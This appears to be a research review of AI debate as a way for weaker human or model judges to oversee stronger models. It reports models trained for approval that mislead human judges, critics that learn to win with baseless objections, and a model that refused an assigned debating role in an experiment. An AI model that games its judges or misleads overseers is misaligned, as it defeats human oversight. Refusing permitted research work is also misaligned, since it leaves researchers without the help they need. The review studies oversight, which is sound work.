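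A group at New York University recruited five people who could not program and asked them what short pieces of code would do. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots with models current in early 2024. Each question gave the judge a Python function, an input, and two possible outputs, one of them a plausible wrong answer that GPT-4 had made up. Judges had help from either a debate between two copies of a model or a consultancy, and they could question the models and search the web.

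All five judges had worked on Khan and colleagues' experiments, so they had practice at judging debates, but they had no knowledge of programming. In each pilot, every judge judged two debates and two consultancies, for 20 judgments on four questions.

| | First pilot | Second pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
| Source of the questions | HumanEval (easier) | APPS (harder) |
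| Right after debate | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Right after consultancy | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average probability on the right answer, debate | 75.5% | 65.5% |
| Average probability on the right answer, consultancy | 82% | 70% |

Across both pilots, judges were right in 16 of 20 debates with two debaters and 19 of 20 consultancies with one consultant. With samples this small, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about a third of the time even if the two procedures were equally good.

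Both wrong verdicts in the first pilot's debates came from the same question. Its function takes a number *x* and a base. As long as *x* is above zero, it divides *x* by the base, writes the remainder at the front of a string of digits, and then subtracts the base from *x*. The judge had to say whether an input of 8 and 3 gives 22 or 222:

1. Dividing 8 by 3 leaves 2, so the string is "2". Subtracting 3 leaves *x* = 5.
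2. Dividing 5 by 3 leaves 2, so the string is "22". Now *x* = 2.
3. Dividing 2 by 3 leaves 2, so the string is "222". Now *x* = −1, and the function stops.

The code therefore returns 222. But it closely resembles a standard program for converting a number to another base, which would replace *x* at each step with the whole-number result of dividing it by the base. That program would return 22, which is 8 in base 3 (2 × 3 + 2). A judge who guessed the function's purpose and searched for "8 in base 3" would have found good evidence for the wrong output. To avoid this mistake, the judge had to know what one line of Python does or trust the debater who explained it correctly.

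The write-up doesn't specify which output the organisers scored as correct. If they scored 22 as correct, the two judges they marked wrong were right about the code as printed.

### Models that could not defend a wrong answer

The researchers used consultancy partly to check the experiment itself. If a model understands code far better than the judge does, a consultant defending a wrong output should often fool the judge. No consultant did so in either pilot. The judges' average confidence figures imply that consultants defended the wrong output five times in the first pilot and only twice in the second, and that judges rejected it every time.

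GPT-4 Turbo argued in vague generalities, even when the researchers prompted it to discuss specific values in the code. Claude 3 Opus refused to help if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone, so the researchers removed the hints. On easy questions, it still often refused, or switched sides and defended the right output. It did this less on harder questions, but there the model arguing for the right output also made many mistakes. The researchers also gave each model a step-by-step record of the code running, altered where necessary to fit the wrong output, but this helped only slightly.

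The team dropped the project in this form. The researcher who wrote it up did not see the pilots as a negative result for debate, since an experiment on supervising deceptive experts needs experts who can deceive.

According to their explanations, the judges managed without knowing any Python partly by noticing failures that anyone could spot. One debater admitted that its own answer was implausible. Another attributed an output to line 15 of the code, then to line 31, then to line 12. A consultant claimed that 14 is less than 5. When the question was whether "Hello world" contains a sentence beginning with the word "I", a consultant defending the wrong answer appealed to the code's "abstract" logic. At least one judge also worked through a function by hand, so some of the easier questions may have required only patience and arithmetic.

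Consistency was a less reliable sign of a correct answer than it seemed, because debaters with the right answer contradicted themselves too. Consistent evidence could also contain errors. One consultancy concerned a function that fills in a list of four numbers and returns the last. The consultant kept repeating that the list was 0, 1, infinity, 2, and the judge accepted 2 as the output because the evidence never changed. The output is 2, but the third number in the list should be 4.

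A better liar could invent false rules for Python that never contradicted each other. The judge would then need an outside source, which is why the researchers provided web search. Judges averaged only about two searches and less than one opened page per session. Some searched for a variable name, which is a label the programmer made up. To search usefully, they needed to know which words in the code belong to Python and which belong to the program. Non-experts on GPQA had a similar problem when they didn't know which physical law a question was about.

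A commenter on the write-up proposed asking both debaters what to look up. Recchia and colleagues' participants got such suggestions from a single model, and their accuracy did not improve. Two opposed debaters might do better, because each would have a reason to point the judge to sources that undermine the other's case.

### Claims about COVID-19 and climate change

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which people already had opinions. They screened 650 people on Prolific and kept 68 as judges, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. The judges decided whether claims about COVID-19 were true or false. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against scientific articles.

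Judges gave an opening answer and then went through three rounds of debate or consultancy, in which they could ask questions. The models were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which argued from reference sources and cited them. The researchers analysed 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
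| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

The paper's summary reports that debate helped mainstream judges by 15.2 points and sceptical judges by 4.7. These figures are debate's lead over consultancy in final accuracy. Both groups gained about 7 points from debate, so they differed less than the figures suggest. The lead is larger for mainstream judges mainly because consultancy made them 7.5 points less accurate. For sceptical judges, more than half of the 4.7-point lead existed before the sessions began. The paper's main text reports that this 4.7-point lead isn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.2), although a figure caption gives a much smaller *p*-value.

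The published version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds climate change as a second subject and reports that debate led by 4 to 10 points across the two. Debate led by 10 points on COVID-19, so the 4-point figure presumably comes from the climate claims.

Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic than consultancy did. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Answering "50%" every time would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

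### Prior belief or missing knowledge?

Rahman and colleagues set out to test whether debate works on people with strong prior beliefs, but those beliefs made almost no difference to how accurately people judged the claims at the start. Sceptical judges began within about 4 points of mainstream ones. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks, and a person can strongly support or oppose masks without knowing whether that is true.

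Both groups lacked knowledge of particular findings. They could understand the claims and follow a debater's description of a study. Judging the study's quality would have taken more training, but the experiment didn't measure how much anyone knew about virology or statistics. Since Rahman and colleagues sorted people by opinion, their results can't show whether better-informed judges gain more or less from debate.

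The clearest difference between the groups appeared when a consultant contradicted a judge's opening answer. Mainstream judges switched to the consultant's side in about 66% of those sessions and sceptical judges in about 52%. Only 39.5% of mainstream judges who started out right kept their answer when the consultant was wrong. One speculative explanation is that people who trust scientific authorities are also more willing to trust an adviser who cites scientific papers. The researchers' test of whether debate's advantage depends on prior belief was inconclusive (*p* = 0.13).

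### Little-known science

Carro and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 507 people, and their paper was accepted at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They wanted subjects on which people's beliefs would be weaker than on COVID-19, so they chose ten little-known scientific topics, including mirror life, 3D-printed organs, exascale computers and supersonic airliners.

For every topic they wrote a true and a false general belief, and ten pairs of specific statements that fit them. For example, someone who thinks nobody has managed to build a reliable supersonic aircraft will tend to believe that the United States only researched supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. In fact, it banned them. Each participant judged a single case:

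1. They chose between the two general beliefs, which let the researchers form groups in which roughly half the people were mistaken.
2. They chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.
3. They read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, with three turns of up to 100 words per side. Others questioned a single consultant for three rounds instead.
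4. They chose again and gave a new confidence rating.

Participants weren't allowed to look anything up. In the debate about supersonic flight, one side said that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976 and that the American ban kept it off profitable routes. The other replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who has never heard of Concorde can follow this exchange but cannot check which debater is making things up.

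| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Average confidence before | 58 | 57 |
| Average confidence after | 68 | 73 |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant (*p* = 0.028, adjusted for multiple tests). Consultancy made people much more confident but no more accurate.

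### How much debate added

The debate group started well below chance (50%), because the people with a false general belief got only 20% of the specific questions right. Their belief led them to the wrong statement, whereas people who were simply ignorant would have guessed and scored about 50%.

A group that starts at 41% accuracy can improve just by becoming less sure of its mistakes. Tossing a coin after reading the debate would have raised its accuracy by almost 9 points. The final 57.6% isn't clearly better than a coin toss, since with 92 people the true figure could plausibly be from 47% to 67%.

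However, people weren't answering at random after the debate. They abandoned only 4 of their 38 right answers, and random guessing would have led them to abandon about half. The headline comparison also leaves out two other groups, 232 people in all, who read a debate and answered again before discussing the question with others. When these groups are combined with the first 92 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% before the debate to 58.6% after it, which is clearly above chance. This gain of about 10 points is probably a better estimate than 16, because it comes from three and a half times as many people.

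It is less certain whether debate beat consultancy. Carro and colleagues report a significant improvement in one group and none in the other, but no direct test between the two for human judges. Comparing the final scores, 57.6% and 48.8%, gives *p* ≈ 0.25. Comparing how much each group changed gives *p* ≈ 0.03, unadjusted for multiple tests, but the debate group had more room to improve. Comparing the final accuracy of all 324 people who read a debate with that of the 80 in consultancy gives *p* ≈ 0.11. A larger consultancy group would help most in resolving this uncertainty.

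In both this experiment and the COVID-19 one, much of debate's advantage over consultancy came from judges being less likely to abandon a right answer. Judges who started with the wrong answer corrected it about as often after debate (19 of 54) as after consultancy (16 of 39), but those who started with the right answer gave it up in 11% of cases after debate and 44% after consultancy. In the COVID-19 experiment, mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies.

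This experiment also comes close to varying what judges know while holding the questions and the help constant. People with the true general belief got 61.7% of the specific questions right before the debate and 70.2% after it. People with the false belief went from 20% to 44.4%, which is still below chance. Debate therefore narrowed the gap from 42 points to 26. However, the beliefs weren't randomly assigned, so the groups may also have differed in education or in how carefully they read. The changes within each group weren't statistically significant on their own.

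### Confidence, and questions nobody debated

Judges who were more confident after a debate were right more often. Among people who read a debate on the question they then answered, accuracy was 61.3% overall, 74% at a confidence of at least 75, and 75% at 85 or above. (The researchers pooled a slightly different set of people for this analysis, so the overall figure differs from the 58.6% above.) Only 27.6% of judgments reached 85. An organisation that acted only on confident verdicts would still be wrong about one time in four on these science questions. By comparison, Khan and colleagues' judges were right 94% of the time when they were at least 75% confident about a hidden story.

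People who were less confident beforehand gained slightly more from debate, by about 4 points, but that difference could easily be chance.

Another 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. After the debate on the American ban, for instance, they might be asked whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. Before the debate, 50.6% of them answered the first question correctly, and afterwards 58.4% answered the new one correctly.

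Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, since 58.4% is almost the same as the result for people who answered the question under debate. But 58.4% isn't significantly above chance, and the true difference between the two groups could be around 15 points in either direction. Transfer is also unusually easy with these materials. Once readers accept that supersonic airliners existed, the false statements in most of the other pairs on that topic stop making sense, so readers can reject them without learning much about aeronautics.

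### Votes and discussions

Carro and colleagues also formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate and combined their separately cast votes. The majority vote was correct 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence gave 45.8% before and 65.3% after, the best result in the experiment.

The weighting itself contributed little, since the difference between 65.3% and 62.5% is only two groups out of 72 (47 versus 45). The gain from voting needs no special explanation, because if three people are each right 59% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right about 63% of the time.

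With weighted votes, groups reached 86.1% when most members held the true general belief, but only 44.4% when most held the false one. An organiser who could choose knowledgeable judges would gain far more from doing so than from choosing the voting rule.

Discussion did not clearly improve judges' accuracy. In one condition, groups of two to four people read a debate and then discussed it for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another, each person deliberated with two language models instructed to defend opposite statements. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, an increase that could be due to chance, and confidence again rose by 5 points.

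### Why the gains were smaller than with hidden stories

The table compares the accuracy of individual judges. The last column gives the share of the distance to a perfect score that debate closed.

| Study | Subject | Before | After debate | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Hidden stories | about 50% | 84% | 68% |
| Khan and colleagues | Hidden stories | 60% | 88% | 70% |
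| Rahman and colleagues | COVID-19 | 63.2% | 70.1% | 19% |
| Carro and colleagues, all 324 people | Little-known science | 48.5% | 58.6% | 20% |

A difference this large probably isn't due to chance. But the experiments differed in much more than the judges' knowledge, and several of the other differences would favour the hidden stories.

The most important difference may be the evidence available to judges. Judges who could not read the story had verified quotations from it, whereas Carro and colleagues' debaters argued from memory, so judges had to take every date and name on trust. GPT-4o cited sources in the COVID-19 debates, but a judge who sees only a citation must still trust the debater's account of what the article found. The lack of verified quotations would hurt an expert much less, because an expert can check claims against what they already know.

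Prior beliefs probably mattered as well. Judges who had never read the story had no opinion about it, so they could follow the better argument. In the science experiment, about half the judges started with a false belief, and the dishonest debater was told to argue in line with it.

The judges also had different amounts of practice. The hidden-story judges had training or regular feedback, and Khan and colleagues' judges made an average of about 45 decisions each. Carro and colleagues' participants judged one case each and got no feedback. We don't know how much they would have improved with practice.

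The quality of the arguments and questions may explain some of the remaining difference. Khan and colleagues selected each speech for persuasiveness, which should have helped the honest side. Careful readers had agreed on the answers to the story questions, but no subject experts checked the science statements. Debate length is a poor explanation because Khan and colleagues' debates were just as short.

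Researchers could test the evidence explanation on the existing science questions by giving half of the judges verified quotations from the sources behind the true statements, and letting the false side quote from those sources too. If these judges' accuracy rose to about 85%, the missing quotations would explain most of the difference, and the judges' lack of scientific training would matter much less than it appears from the table.

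The same approach wouldn't settle the matter for code. The non-programmers in the New York pilots could already see the complete function, which is better evidence than any quotation, but they couldn't read it. They also had the practice that Carro and colleagues' participants lacked. Their 80% accuracy in debates is not far below the results for hidden stories, but the models they faced never fooled them in consultancy. The same five people might have done much worse against a model that could lie consistently about Python.

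## Language models as stand-in judges of different ability

To find the minimum expertise a judge needs, a study would have to give the same questions and debates to judges at several levels of expertise. None of the human studies so far did this. The closest compared only two groups, people with true general beliefs about little-known science and people with false ones.

Using language models makes it much cheaper to compare judges of different ability. Researchers can give the same debates to a weak model and then to stronger ones, and can measure each model's unaided accuracy by asking it the questions directly. Kenton and colleagues used models as judges to save money and time, and their study took about 5 million model calls. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 verdicts from models, compared with 507 from people. If debate stops helping judges below some level of ability,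 researchers could in principle find that threshold in data like these.

### Four judges and nine sets of questions

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues ran the first broad test of language models as stand-in judges. Gemini Pro 1.5 was used for all the debaters and consultants. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself, all far weaker than current models. Gemma was the worst judge, GPT-3.5 and Pro 1.0 were about equal, and Pro 1.5 was the best.

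The judges answered two-option questions from nine sets, with 128 questions from each:

- In three sets, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. These were QuALITY, BoolQ (questions about short articles) and the version of GPQA with an explanatory article.
- In five sets, nobody had an article. These were MMLU, ordinary GPQA, TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions), and sets on mathematics and formal logic.
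- One set combined college-level questions with images. Only Pro 1.5 could read images, so it was the only judge.

Debate beat coin-toss consultancy in all three groups, but that is a weak baseline. Comparing debate with the judge answering alone is more informative.

| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | No article |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better with debate | Worse with debate |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
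| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

When the article was hidden from the judges, debate made three of the four more accurate, but all four did better still when they could read the article themselves. On questions that had no article, debate clearly helped only GPT-3.5, and it made Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself, less accurate. On questions with images, debate made no clear difference.

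Khan and colleagues had seen a similar split with model judges. Debate helped when the story was hidden from the judge, but not on other question sets where the judge and debaters were the same model and saw the same material. Quotations may explain part of this difference. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey after the experiment, 13 said they relied mostly on quotations, which debaters can't provide when there is no article.

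Only GPQA questions appeared both with and without a hidden article, so they come closest to a direct comparison of an information gap with a knowledge gap. But an accuracy of 60% on 128 questions is uncertain by more than 8 points either way. Kenton and colleagues base their main conclusions on results pooled across sets, which are weak evidence about graduate science in particular.

In open consultancy, where the consultant chooses which answer to argue for, judges agreed with the consultant about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Such a judge can't be more accurate than one who always agrees with the consultant. If the consultant is right on 84% of questions and the judge agrees with it 90% of the time regardless, the judge will be right on about 77% (0.84 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.1).

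When an opponent attacked the chosen answer, judges caught far more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones. On questions without a hidden article, the strongest judge was about as accurate as in open consultancy, and the weaker judges did worse. The weaker judges had more trouble telling a good objection from a bad one.

### Thirteen judges ranked by general ability

Four judges are too few to locate a threshold. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models as both judges and debaters in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The ratings ran from 1103 for Llama 3.2 3B to 1377 for a version of GPT-4o.

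Every model judged three-round debates between copies of every other model, on 20 questions from each of four sets: TruthfulQA, QuALITY, BoolQ and a logic set. From the results, the researchers gave each model one rating as a judge, *J*, and another as a debater, *D*, on the scale that chess players use. The judge's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((*D* − *J*)/400))

so equal ratings mean a 50% chance, and a judge rated 100 points above the debaters has a 64% chance.

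Engels and colleagues theorize that a model's skill at a task stays flat until its general ability reaches some minimum, then rises linearly with general ability until the model has mastered the task, and then levels off. An expertise floor would look like the lower flat stretch.

On TruthfulQA, judges' ratings rose with general ability, while debaters' ratings stayed about the same. Results were similar on QuALITY and the logic set, but on BoolQ both ratings changed little. The researchers found this promising because more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge. In discussing debate, they describe a slope and don't mention a flat stretch at low ability, but with only 20 questions per set, a small bend would be hard to detect.

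A more basic problem is that a judge earns credit for a right verdict whether it learned the answer from the debate or already knew it, which makes it hard to infer from these ratings the minimum ability a judge needs. A model that would get 60% alone and 80% after the debate looks the same as one that would get 80% both times, although the debate helped only the first. Recchia and colleagues made a similar objection to Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiment. It applies here too, since stronger models tend to know more of the answers to a public test like TruthfulQA. The objection is weaker for QuALITY because the judge couldn't see the story, although the story may have been in a model's training data.

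The paper also estimates how well a chain of overseers would work, with each model overseeing a stronger one. For a total gap of 400 rating points, the estimated success rate is 51.7% for debate and between 9% and 14% for three other games, such as finding a hidden backdoor in code. Debate's lead comes mostly from the way the games are scored. Engels and colleagues note that a judge who picks a side at random wins half of all debates, whereas random players almost never win the other games.

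### When the critic knows more than the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* comes closer to isolating what debate adds. A proposer writes a solution to a problem, a critic says whether it agrees, and a weaker judge labels the solution right or wrong. The judge sees the whole problem and solution, so there is no information gap between it and the debaters. For comparison, the same judge also labels the solution after hearing only the proposer defend it.

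The problems were 976 programming contest tasks and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids. The researchers scored judges by *macro-F1*, the average of one score for identifying right solutions and another for identifying wrong ones. This penalises a judge who accepts everything. If 74% of solutions are right, accepting them all gives 74% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only about 0.43.

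The table shows debate's gain over consultancy in points, where one point is 0.01 macro-F1. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking itself.

| Debaters | Judge | Problems | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate | Checking, consultancy | Checking, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65.2% | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
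| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59.0% | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 52.0% | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gains in the top three rows are statistically significant, and the differences in the other two are not. The two judges that solved the fewest problems alone both gained a lot. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, but it could use a critic's objection to a proposed solution. A judge that is very bad at answering a question can therefore still be good enough to judge a debate about it, at least when solutions are easier to check than to find.

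The judge's ability to *label* solutions did matter. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was slightly worse than the judge or less than a point better, so it could add almost nothing. Carro and colleagues summarise the result as showing that debate helps only when the debaters classify answers better than the judge.

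The paper adds another condition, that the judge must check the critic's objection and not merely repeat it. gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 31% with one. Both conditions held in the same three pairings and failed in the same two, so these results can't show whether either alone would be enough.

In the pairings where debate worked, judges who had seen the critic's argument scored within 3 points of the critic's own score, so copying the critic's "agree" or "disagree" would have worked about as well as judging. The judges' own checking might help more against a dishonest critic, but these critics were free to say what they thought. Judges also did as well with only the critic's opening statement as with the full debate.

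In one part of the study, the researchers changed only the judge. They gave the debates and consultancies between Qwen3.5-122B models to a stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B itself.

| Macro-F1 on code | Qwen3.5-35B as judge | Qwen3.5-122B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| After consultancy | 0.692 | 0.805 |
| After debate | 0.833 | 0.837 |
| Gain from debate, in points | 14.0 | 3.3 |

The weaker judge gained four times as much as the stronger one and ended up almost level with it. Over this range of ability, less able judges needed the critic more and could still use it, so any minimum ability needed to use the critic must lie below this range. The researchers also tried a different judge for their smallest pair of models, but that judge got stuck repeating itself so often that they left out the scores.

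Simplifying the judge's instructions also raised Qwen3.5-35B's score after consultancy from 0.692 to 0.774, a gain about 70% as large as the one from replacing it with the larger model. Debate's lead fell to 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the more reliable estimate. A measured threshold could therefore easily change if the judge's instructions were reworded.

### Judges who already know the answers

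Carro and colleagues tested eight models as judges of the science debates that people had judged. Six of the results are below.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain in accuracy after debate and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4 also lost accuracy after debate (*p* = 0.068), and its loss after questioning a single consultant was statistically significant. The other two judges, both small open models, lost accuracy after debate as well.

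Most of these judge models could answer most of the questions before the debates, probably because the facts were in their training data. The people who read the debates started at about 48%. Debate could inform those people, but for a model that started at 93% it could do little except correct a few errors or turn correct answers into wrong ones. The paper's title contrasts humans with "weaker AI models", but that contrast is partly about prior knowledge.

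The researchers tried to make the models more like mistaken people by instructing them to hold a true or a false belief about each topic. This lowered average accuracy before the debate to around 50%. After the debate, Claude Sonnet 4 had moved further towards its assigned belief, with accuracy rising from 91% to 93% for true beliefs and falling from 13% to 8% for false ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with false beliefs rose from 4% to 20%.

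But a model that plays a mistaken person was still trained on the fact, so it is a poor imitation of someone who has never heard of mirror life. The instructions also told the model both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change its mind if the debate gave strong reasons, so the results may partly measure how each model balances those two requests.

Panels of these role-playing models give some support to the worry that identical judges make the same mistakes. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. In panels of seven drawn from five different models, it rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed panels also had varied demographic personas, so the improvement may not come from mixing the models.

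### Is there a threshold?

A model may need some minimum of general ability before reading a debate helps it judge. The best evidence for this is that small models have repeatedly failed to benefit. Gemma 7B gained nothing in 2024, and Qwen3-4B gained nothing in 2026. Gemma-3-4B lost 25 points, and the two other small judges in the same study also got worse. The number before the "B" in these names usually gives the model's size in billions of parameters, the values adjusted during training.

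I wouldn't put a number on that minimum, because the studies used different questions, debaters and instructions. Qwen3-4B may have failed only because its critic had nothing to add, and larger judges failed too, including gpt-oss-20B and Claude Sonnet 4. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters, but not much weaker or nearly equal. They call this tentative because they didn't vary the gap directly. Human judges also fit the pattern badly, since they were presumably further below the debaters than most of the model judges were and still gained from debate.

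A model's "ability" combines several things that a study of expertise needs to separate. A smaller model usually knows fewer facts, reasons less well and loses track of long texts more easily. Gemma-3-4B knew far more of the science answers than the human participants did, yet after reading the debates it did no better than chance. It must have lacked something other than subject knowledge, perhaps the ability to weigh two arguments without being swayed by the wrong one. An educated adult who has never studied chemistry has nearly the opposite weakness. A minimum ability level found with small models is therefore a minimum for general judging skill, and it doesn't show how much chemistry a person needs to know.

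Some of the failures may also be specific to models. Kenton and colleagues found that their judges often favoured an answer because of its position, and did so more in debates than when answering directly. The researchers suspect that training had prepared the models to answer questions but not to judge arguments. Asking judges to write out their reasoning before the verdict either made no difference or made them worse, possibly because weak judges then preferred their own reasoning to the debaters'.

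The condition about the critic is more likely to carry over to human judges, because it hardly depends on whether the judge is a person or a model. A critic can't improve a judge's verdicts unless it knows something the judge doesn't. That will nearly always be true when a non-expert judges a capable model on graduate chemistry. It is much less certain that the person will check an objection rather than just take the critic's word for it. Recchia and colleagues' participants became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers even after searching the web.

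## Judges facing models trained to convince them

In most experiments so far, the models argued for an answer because a prompt told them to, and had not been trained to persuade the judge. Khan and colleagues also selected the most persuasive of 16 drafts, and their human judges did better with the stronger debaters. Training applies more pressure than this selection because it repeatedly rewards a model for whatever the judge approves of. The model can earn approval by being right or by exploiting the judge's systematic errors, which in theory could let a dishonest debater win. A judge who knew enough to supervise the model before training might therefore know too little afterwards.

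### People judging a model trained for approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested human judges against models trained to convince them. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The study used two small models, each with about 7 billion parameters. One chose between two answers to a question about a QuALITY story and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs for problems from APPS, which also supplied the harder questions in the New York code pilots.

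The researchers trained the models with automatic rewards that approximated human approval. For the stories, they tried one reward that predicted verdicts collected in Khan and colleagues' study and another that predicted the preferences of Chatbot Arena users. They rewarded the programming model for passing two simple tests, because programmers in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. People then judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which were which.

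| | Stories, Khan stand-in | Stories, Arena stand-in | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Wrong verdicts after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs approved after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

The models became more convincing but hardly any better at the tasks. With the first stand-in, people judging the story answers were less accurate than random guessing.

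These judges had relevant skills. The 35 who judged story answers were native English speakers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. They had the story, but only three minutes to use it. The ten who judged programs were students of computer science or electronic engineering with experience in Python. They had ten minutes, and could run the code and write their own tests. Neither group had anything hidden from them. They mainly lacked time, so this experiment tested how well skilled people judge under time pressure.

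Despite their training in programming, nine of the ten programmers made more errors on the trained model's programs, although on average they spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540). The trained model's wrong programs often passed every test the programmers wrote. They were also harder to read, so the programmers relied more on their tests and less on following the code. Knowing Python was less useful when there was no time to read a tangled program, but it may have kept the programmers cautious. Those who were misled were mostly 75% sure of their verdict, while more of the story judges became completely certain of a wrong answer.

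Judges who catch fewer errors also find it harder to do better than they would by accepting every answer. The programmers caught about 70% of wrong programs before the training and 52% after it. If the model they supervised were right 75% of the time, they would beat accepting everything only by rejecting fewer than 23% of the correct programs before the training, and fewer than 17% after it.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare judges of different ability, so their results can't show how much more expertise would have been enough. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training set-up unrealistic and very easy for a model to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim. They don't dispute that optimising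 for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

The bugs don't change what the human judges did, so the study is still evidence that skilled people in a hurry can miss errors in outputs that a model has learned to make convincing. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary training produces such outputs.

Judges can have trouble even with easy material. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) describes a tension between a model's performance and the legibility of its solutions in grade-school maths, which almost any adult judge knows well enough.

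### Training debaters against each other

Debate might protect a judge better than hearing from one model, because training also improves the opponent.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to win debates against copies of itself about QuALITY stories the judge couldn't see. It separately trained a consultant to convince the judge without an opponent. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, first trained on human verdicts from the studies by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues. Without that training, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time.

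Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 points over the same period, even though nobody rewarded the debaters for improving it. Training also raised how often the consultant convinced the judge, from 36% to about 50%, but the judge was no more accurate with the trained consultant than with the untrained one.

After training, the debater quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, while the consultant quoted 70% less, though the drop was barely statistically significant. Nearly all the quotations in the consultant's second speech repeated ones from its first.

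The researchers also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which had no special training as a judge. The two judges' rankings of how convincing different versions of the debater were had a correlation of 0.98, compared with only 0.51 for versions of the consultant. The consultant had apparently learned what worked on one judge. If human judges also have individual weaknesses, the minimum expertise measured with one judge could be wrong for another who knows just as much.

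Much of debate's advantage came from the judge seeing a case for each answer. Averaged over the stages of training, the judge's accuracy was 68% with one consultant. It was 72% when the judge scored a consultant for each answer separately and the researchers averaged the scores. Accuracy rose to 75% when the judge read both consultants' cases side by side and to 77% with debate, so letting the debaters respond to each other added at most 2 points.

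This is a favourable setting, since the judge could rely on verified quotations.

### Training against a judge who sees the whole problem

Two experiments from 2026 removed the information gap. In both, a model wrote a solution to a maths problem, a second copy of that model criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The debate training used only the judge's verdicts, not the correct answers.

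Wells and colleagues (2026) found that the solver became more accurate during training, but the critic learned to win with baseless objections and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. A stronger judge slowed this but didn't prevent it. The solver had nearly mastered the problems before training began, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* suggests that this is why Wells and colleagues restricted how much it could reason.

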